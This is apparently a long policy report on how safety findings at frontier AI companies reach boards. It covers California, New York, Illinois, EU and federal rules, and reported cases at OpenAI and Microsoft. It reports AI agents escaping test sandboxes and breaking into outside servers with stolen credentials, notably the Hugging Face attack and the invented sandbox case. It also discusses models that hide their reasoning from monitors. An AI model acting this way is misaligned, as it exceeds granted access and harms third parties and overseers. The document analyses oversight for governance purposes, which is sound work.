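The quarterly reports may still matter under Delaware law, because a disclosure in one would give a shareholder with a red-flag claim dated evidence that a warning reached the directors. If the disclosure alleged a violation of SB 53, the directors would also find it harder to call the problem a mere business risk. After the second Boeing ruling, though, a modest response from management would usually protect the directors.

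#### Penalties

A large developer can owe a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits, fails to report a critical safety incident to the state, or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

This list omits the anonymous channel and the quarterly reports to directors. Both requirements are in California's Labor Code, in a chapter that sets no fine. A company that never shared disclosures with its directors would therefore not owe the million-dollar penalty for that failure alone, unless its framework had promised to share them.

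A covered employee can sue, and a court can award her lawyers' fees if she wins. In a retaliation case, she must show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask for a court order while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

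These remedies are much more useful to someone who has lost her job than to an engineer who suspects that her anonymous disclosure never reached the board. The engineer would probably have to identify herself to sue, and she may have no way of seeing what the directors received.

From 2027, California's attorney general must send the legislature and governor an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make to the state. The summary will not show how many disclosures stayed inside companies or what directors did with them.

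### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), they share a core template with California's law. All three require large developers to publish a framework and describe their internal governance in it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Later amendments replaced the protocol with a framework like California's, which lets companies decide more of their own governance.

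The RAISE Act doesn't include SB 53's whistleblower chapter, so a developer in New York need not set up an anonymous channel or send disclosures to its directors, and an employee's report could go no further than her supervisor. Staff there rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects more people than SB 53 does, because it covers contractors and employees in any job who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They don't have to show that the danger could kill fifty people.

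Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law creates confidential channels and protections for employees who raise AI safety concerns. Davis Wright Tremaine considers its internal reporting duties stronger than those in the other two states.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither California's SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such mandate in the United States. According to the synopsis in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results.

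An outside auditor might discover that managers were leaving things out of the directors' papers. But a compliance audit checks the company against its obligations, many of which come from the framework. If the framework doesn't require serious findings to go to the board, the company could pass even if its directors never hear about them.

Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a violation and $3 million for a repeat violation. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. None of these firms describes a duty for directors to respond to an audit or an employee's disclosure.

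### European law

#### A duty to test

The EU's AI Act places its strictest rules for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to regulators.

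This is a clearer duty to look for problems than anything in SB 53, which mainly requires a company to follow its own written plan. If the engineer's company sold its model in Europe without testing whether the model would misuse its access to computers, it might have broken the law even if its framework never promised such a test. The company could still argue that its other tests were enough, since the Act doesn't specify a sandbox test either. These rules may also not cover a model that the company uses only internally, because they mostly apply to models that a provider places on the EU market.

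The Act doesn't say who in the company must receive the results. A separate set of rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, requires an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Those rules don't automatically apply to the developer of a general-purpose model.

#### Who is responsible for risk

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills some of this gap. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

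The safety chapter asks signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk. A company can satisfy this by giving oversight to a board committee, such as risk or audit, or to another suitable independent body. Executives who run research or product development own the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not run the activities that produce the risk. Someone such as a head of internal audit assures the board or the independent body that the whole process works.

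This is close to the Three Lines Model that Schuett recommends. Its main advantage for the sandbox finding is that the officer who monitors risk doesn't run the team that wants to ship, so she can ask the manager for the log without worrying about her own launch date. The head of internal audit could check whether she had asked. But the code doesn't require her to report any particular finding to the board by a set time, and it lets the directors decide how to respond.

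Under the code, companies should also promote a healthy risk culture. Examples include staff using internal reporting channels and the company acting appropriately on their reports. A board could usefully ask management whether these things happen, but a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company's culture was unhealthy.

#### Whistleblowers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel and to designate an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. That person or department must acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently, and give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgement.

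The designated person is a kind of reporting officer who responds to reports but doesn't have to search for problems. She must act on each report, which is a stronger duty than California's requirement to give monthly updates, but she doesn't have to tell the directors. In the invented case, the engineer could receive her acknowledgement two days before the release and her feedback months after it.

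The directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, former workers and job applicants. It also lets people report to the authorities without first using the company's channel. The Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for such reports in November 2025. National governments decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

To use the directive, the engineer would have to report a breach of the AI Act, not just a danger. The directive also takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, so a colleague in the company's Paris office could rely on French law and courts, while the engineer would probably find it much harder to enforce these rights from San Francisco.

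### Bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is the simplest of the federal proposals. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a House version. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report, internally or to the government, violations of federal law involving AI or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. The engineer could therefore use it even if the sandbox escape broke no law. It would not require anyone to create a reporting channel or to tell the board anything.

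It has not become law. Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, included support for AI whistleblowers in a larger package in April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

#### The Great American AI Act

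In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, large developers would have to hire government-licensed organisations to check that they follow their frameworks and that the frameworks are good enough. This would address a weakness of the Illinois audit, because a vague framework could fail the check.

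The draft would also ban AI companies from retaliating against employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal AI law. A worker who lost her job could get it back, along with twice her lost pay plus interest, compensation and legal costs. Trahan's office describes this section as protecting reports of legal violations, so it may be narrower than Obernolte's separate bill.

For three years, the draft would displace state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says this could include the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn the leading state rules on transparency, audits and retaliation into national standards, but it doesn't mention SB 53's anonymous reporting channel or quarterly reports to directors.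 If the draft displaced these without replacing them, whistleblowers would have better remedies after losing their jobs but a weaker route to the board.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Capitol Releases describes it as an update of the parts of the earlier draft that concern the Commerce Department. The bill leaves out the draft's section on whistleblowers, but this may have more to do with procedure than with policy. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science, and a different committee usually handles employment law.

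The bill's audit provisions are stronger than those in the state laws. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a large developer would need an annual compliance audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also have to retain an independent verification organisation. The organisation would continuously assess the company's governance and safeguards, and could see unredacted records at any time.

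An evaluator with that much access might find the sandbox log before the release. If it concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill would therefore let the secretary act when the board won't, but only in extreme cases, and the engineer's finding is probably not one. For anything less serious, the summary mentions no requirement that anyone tell the directors or that the directors respond.

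The version introduced in July would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists these as risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

Whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas, so SB 53's anonymous channel might remain in force. Covered employees can use it to report violations of California's transparency rules, but if federal law displaced those rules, there would be few violations left to report. The engineer would then have to show a catastrophic danger, which is harder for her than showing a violation.

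Trahan has since changed her position on state law. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand, but had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a *Politico* report that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, while Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan AI laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

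### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main commitments, which the accord calls four layers of controls and audits.

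Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to prevent them from hacking or getting into technical systems "in unintended ways". An internal team will check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board will oversee this work, receive reports from the teams that run the controls, the internal team that checks them and the outside auditor or evaluator, and ensure that "any issues identified are remediated".

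The engineer's finding fits the first commitment almost exactly, because her model reached a server it was not supposed to. She wouldn't need to show a risk to fifty lives or a breach of a framework. The board committee would also hear from the people who operate the controls, so the report wouldn't have to come through the executives who want to release the model. On paper, the accord covers all three steps, from finding a safety problem to getting the directors to respond.

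Some of the accord's wording is still vague. Directors have to ensure that the company remedies a problem, but the accord doesn't state that a release must wait until it has. The manager's summary described the sandbox problem as "fixed", and a committee that accepted this could believe it had done its job. The directors would need to ask what counts as fixed and who checked.

The accord's larger weakness is enforcement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that never appointed the board committee would break a public promise and could be embarrassed, but the accord provides no penalty. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to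 turn these steps into law later. If Congress did so, the committee would be the part most worth keeping, because the American bills and state laws specify so little of what directors must do.

### Which texts reach each step

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Must someone look for problems? | Must a finding reach the board? | Must the board act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Mostly as the company's framework provides | Yes, every quarter, if a covered employee uses the anonymous channel at a large developer | No |
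| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Mostly as the framework provides | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As the framework provides, plus an annual outside audit | Staff channels and published audit results may help | No duty reported |
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models in force | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Not specified | No, but the company must mitigate systemic risks |
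| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes | Assurance goes to the board or another independent body | Oversight, with no set response |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 | No | No | No, but a designated person must follow up |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed | No | No | No |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, through licensed outside auditors | Not specified | Not specified |
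| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Not passed; Trahan is revising it | Yes, through audits and, at very large developers, continuous verification | Not specified | Not specified, but the commerce secretary could suspend a model |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | Yes | Yes, through reports to an independent committee | Yes, the committee must ensure that the company fixes problems |

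## What happened when AI company staff raised safety concerns?

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, where staff have warned executives, and sometimes directors, about weak security and poor monitoring of models. Several of these warnings went higher in the company than the engineer's memo did in most versions of the invented case. What happened next is harder to establish, because the evidence consists of a few documents, the recollections of journalists' unnamed sources, and the company's statements in its own defense.

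### What company policies promise

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. It gives staff several internal routes, including an anonymous hotline, and tells them they may also go to government agencies. A few months earlier, U.S. senators had sent the company a letter asking it to describe its whistleblowing channels and say who they report to. If hotline complaints go to a company's lawyers, the lawyers can hold back a complaint about a model, just as the lawyers in the invented case held back the memo.

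Anthropic gave its board a clearer role in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. Staff could anonymously tell a designated officer about a possible breach of the policy. The officer had to report substantial cases to the board regularly, and a complaint about the officer could go to a director instead. But because this process dealt with breaches of the policy, the test engineer would have had to argue that the sandbox escape was one. She might have found it easier to show that the escape was dangerous.

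California's SB 53 has since required large developers to provide at least an anonymous reporting channel and quarterly reports to directors. These developers almost certainly include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A Google DeepMind researcher in London probably can't rely on the channel required by California law, so she depends more on what the company chooses to offer.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

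In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it to do so. OpenAI removed the clause and told former staff it would not enforce their promises.

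These agreements didn't prevent a current employee from writing to a director, so they didn't directly block any of the three steps. But they made it safer to ignore her, because a manager who suppresses a test result has less to fear if the engineer who found it can't talk about the company after she leaves.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints the text. The signatories asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that stop people from criticising the companies over risks, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other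 routes have failed.

Companies would probably find the last request hardest to accept, because each employee would decide for herself whether the other routes had failed. SB 53 later met part of the request for an anonymous channel, but it doesn't require companies to set up a route to an independent organisation.

### Security warnings that reached the directors

Some OpenAI staff were worried about the company's security even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people told Reuters that employees had taken these concerns to senior executives and the board, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's technology fairly easily. Anyone with access to its code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones they didn't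 work on. Some employees came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details from staff discussions of the company's technology. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, according to two people quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

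Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, disagreed about the danger. He wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some directors in 2023. OpenAI dismissed him the following spring. He says the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but that the real motive was political. OpenAI says his security concerns "did not lead to his separation". The company also disputes his description of its security and says it dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined.

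Both the breach and the memo reached directors, so the first two steps worked. The directors' response to either is not public. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, has restricted access to sensitive work and keeps much of its most sensitive code in separate repositories. One person told Reuters that an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure in August 2026. If the early warnings were as clear as the employees remember, OpenAI took nearly four years to make a change on that scale, and did so only after its own agents had attacked another company.

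In October 2026 federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and several former employees told Reuters they were not surprised. Prosecutors also say the engineer used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, which is closer than the hidden device to the staff's earlier complaints about careless access to code.

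OpenAI may also have failed to look for some problems. Three people told Reuters that it had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes. Staff often modified these tools, and the company did not always check whether the changes had made them less secure. Such a review might catch a mistake like the password left in a configuration file in the invented case. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

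Staff reportedly also warned the board about the technology itself. In a letter to Altman, members of Congress Warren and Trahan cited a 2023 Reuters report that researchers had told the board about an AI breakthrough before it removed him that November. The timing doesn't prove that the warning caused his removal.

### The emails before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. To get information for a task, the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The model in the invented case did much the same on a smaller scale.

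Two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The *New York Times* saw the emails and described them in an article that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees say that the company added no new security measures, and that staff raised similar concerns for months but OpenAI either dismissed them or acted too slowly.

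An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. He added that the company needed to move faster on security and had slowed some AI development. In the published article, he did not dispute that the exchange took place.

The two employees identified the gap and told executives who had the power to close it. The accounts don't suggest that those executives told the directors, so the warning seems to have stopped just below the board. The executives responsible for the schedule decided to prioritize it.

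A board that had seen the emails might not have prevented the attack. According to the *Times*, staff complained in them about monitoring in general and did not predict that agents would break into another company. Directors might also have accepted the argument about release dates. But they would have known they were accepting a risk, and they could have asked what better monitoring would cost.

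OpenAI may have had a more specific warning by June. In September, the U.S. Senate (2026) published a letter that refers to an earlier incident involving a German website. Outside researchers suggest that OpenAI knew by June that its agents had hijacked the site, and that the company cut off the agents' access. The letter asks when the board's Safety and Security Committee learned of "these breaches" and what part it played in overseeing the response.

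If the researchers are right, somebody at OpenAI had seen real misbehaviour before the July attack, which is a stronger red flag than a general complaint. An officer who kept this from the board might have breached her oversight duty, depending on whether she understood the danger or thought cutting off access had solved the problem. Her emails would probably be the best evidence, but shareholders can rarely get them before suing.

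People outside OpenAI also had trouble getting its attention. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, reported a flaw that could expose all of a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. He says his report stalled in OpenAI's official reporting programme. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its head of security, Dane Stuckey, who were all responsive. A test engineer without such contacts would have to rely on the official programme.

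### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The news came out two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the testing organisation that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack.

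*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes the leak inquiry that preceded the dismissals. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. Investigators suspected that the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR with its investigation. They asked the three employees to unlock their phones and found that some had set their messages to him to disappear. OpenAI fired all three about a week later. They deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

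All three say they had warned colleagues about possible new AI designs that would be harder to understand or control. Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, in a chain of thought that researchers can read to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's investigators used these records to work out what the agents had done to Hugging Face. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning, and he says he discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member. Korbak had argued inside the company that METR might not get enough access.

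| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
| Jasmine Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it |

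OpenAI has given few details. It first said, on 1 October, that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to NDTV's *Fired For Prioritising Safety*. Eight days later, in a longer statement printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company alleged "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

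Balesni calls the stated reasons a pretext, and Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had spent months raising concerns about monitoring. Some evidence supports them. OpenAI gave them no written explanation, and it sent Korbak to work with an outside investigator and then dismissed him, he says, over how he did that work. The case against Wang is also puzzling, because a spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had no problem with her access to the executive's email. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard.

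OpenAI was, however, investigating a real leak. The spokeswoman said staff did not have approval to use Signal, the messaging app in question, although this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice, which may well be true, but they also erased evidence that might have cleared him. OpenAI may be holding back details to protect the researchers' privacy. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell whether it dismissed them for serious misconduct, for minor breaches it would have forgiven in less troublesome employees, or for speaking up.

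If SB 53 covered their reports, the researchers would have to show only that speaking up contributed to their dismissals, even if OpenAI also had other motives. The burden of proof would then shift to OpenAI.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the way it handled the dismissals may discourage other employees from raising concerns. Korbak says former colleagues tell him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. He is not a neutral witness, but a cautious employee who doesn't know which rule the three broke might reasonably avoid doing anything similar. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of self-policing.

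#### Who received their letter

News reports disagree about who received the letter that the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on 8 October. The *Journal* says they wrote to OpenAI's board, and TRT Haber, a Turkish broadcaster, repeats this. NPR says the letter went to the company's "safety leadership". The letter itself, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, opens with a greeting to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

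The first of these is a committee led by four directors, which OpenAI's board formed to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Its members now include Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he had joined the nonprofit board and would serve on the committee. The Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, reviews reports on what models can do and makes recommendations before a release. The researchers therefore addressed some directors directly but not the board as a whole, so the *Journal* and NPR are each partly right.

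They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules on how staff may work with outsiders. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. The letter probably reached the second step, and the company's public answer was friendly, though agreeing with a letter takes little effort.

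On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

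Under those terms, the test engineer could tell an Apollo researcher about the sandbox escape and show him where to find the log. If the researcher confirmed the finding himself, he could publish it, although OpenAI could ask him to redact confidential details. If he found nothing in writing, he could report only that the company had declined to confirm something.

### Other companies

Less is publicly known about other companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. His warning concerned the whole industry, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic's own reporting channels work. It soon helped persuade the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI to endorse the idea of slowing down, which an internal memo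 could hardly have done. Wang and other staff at AI companies had been urging a slowdown since the summer.

A case at Microsoft is closer to the invented one. In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering manager, found a way around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its products. He said Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, and that its lawyers later told him to take down a public letter about the problem. The ordinary channel had failed at the second step, so in March 2024 he wrote directly to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, and made the letters public. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns, and within days it had blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. It is unclear whether the directors acted on his letter or managers reacted to the bad publicity.

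Sometimes staff had no timely warning to pass on because nobody noticed the problem while it was happening. DT Next reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. OpenAI also missed cases of unauthorised internet access, which a later review found.

### Why successes are hard to see

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company said its own researchers had raised security concerns. This looks like a success for internal reporting, since employees told people who could stop the release and the company stopped it. It is unclear whether the directors made the decision or heard about it afterwards. The account also comes from OpenAI, which was under heavy criticism and had good reason to show that it listened to its staff.

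The public learned of this success because the model was important and a release was coming. If the test engineer's memo had gone straight to the safety committee and the company had quietly delayed its model by three weeks, no customer would have been harmed, and she would have had no reason to call a journalist. The company could have announced what had happened, but it would have had to admit that its model stole a password. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

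Some reporting failures are hard to detect. If a manager softens an engineer's safety report and the engineer assumes the directors read the original, neither the engineer nor the directors know that anything went wrong. The best-known cases involve people who went directly to executives or directors, partly because those people know whom they told and what answer they got. These cases probably exaggerate how often warnings reach the top and are ignored, compared with how often they are lost on the way. We also can't use them to estimate what share of warnings end well.

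Companies could publish better evidence without revealing secrets, such as how many safety concerns staff raised in a year, how many reached the board, how long that took and how many led to a delay or a new safeguard. Dates would be especially useful. If OpenAI answered the Senate's question about when its safety committee learned of the breaches, outsiders could compare that date with the dates of the two employees' emails, the German website incident and the attack on Hugging Face.

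## Can and will the board act on what it is told?

Directors who receive a complete safety report before a release may have a legal duty to respond and the power to stop the release, but they also have to be willing to use that power. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had clear authority to dismiss their chief executive and did so, but four days later they agreed to take him back.

### What the law leaves to the directors

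Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors who make a business decision have informed themselves, are acting in good faith and honestly believe the decision is best for the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut this presumption, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise. If the directors read the memo, question the security officer for twenty minutes and vote eight to three to release the model on schedule, a court will almost certainly leave the vote alone. It would also leave alone a vote to wait three weeks, even if the company then lost half its customers to a rival.

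The rule doesn't protect directors who knowingly let the company break the law, or who have a personal stake in the outcome. It also covers only decisions, including a deliberate decision to do nothing. Directors who never considered the memo can't rely on the rule, but a shareholder would still have to show that the directors consciously disregarded a red flag.

#### Public benefit corporations

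Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that neither the statute nor any court has explained how directors of a public benefit corporation should balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. A board could give profit a weight of 20% and the other two interests 40% each, and presumably it could also give profit 80%. The directors satisfy the statute if they are informed and disinterested and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision. They can therefore order an expensive delay without pretending that it will pay off, but the balancing test does not encourage them to do so.

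Few people can enforce the directors' duty to balance interests. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to the people whom the company might harm, so a customer whose servers the engineer's model attacked could not sue them for weighing her interests badly. Only shareholders can sue, and in an unlisted company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI, 2% would be worth roughly $15 billion. The OpenAI nonprofit owned 26% of the company after its 2025 restructuring, and a lawyer for Microsoft put the nonprofit's stake at about $200 billion in May 2026, according to Piedmont Exedra.

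Shareholders of a listed company can sue if they hold 2% of its shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's opening share price in November 2026, $2 million would buy about 18,000 shares. A shareholder with that much money at stake might complain that the directors had neglected safety, or just as easily that they had delayed a profitable model too long.

### OpenAI in November 2023

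In 2023 OpenAI's board had unusually wide legal freedom to put safety ahead of profit. It was the board of a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's for-profit business. The directors chose their own successors, so no investor could vote them out, not even Microsoft, which held 49% of the business. OpenAI had also warned its investors that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

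#### What directors say Altman kept from them

Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University who sat on OpenAI's board, said that Sam Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied to the directors (Fortune, 2024). She testified in 2026 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media (Daily Journal, 2026).

Her testimony came in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, told the court that the board had been extremely concerned about releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account fits Toner's.

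In the allegation closest to the engineer's problem, Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman released OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo model in November 2023 without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert, said that if this was true, the board could not accept it, even for a model that turned out to be safe. That seems right, because a board that objects only after an accident has no control over the next release.

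It is less clear whether this was true. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had included the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's review in a memo to other directors. In October 2025 he testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

#### Five days

Sutskever's 52-page memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The independent directors had asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, most of which came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo only to those directors, in a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

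On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They told Microsoft only moments before announcing publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, who lost his post as chair of the board, resigned as president the same day.

Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered him and Brockman jobs running a new research team. More than nine in ten employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless Altman came back and the board resigned. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures from 770 employees, while Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, count nearly 670 from 700. The signatories included Murati, who had supplied the evidence, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal.

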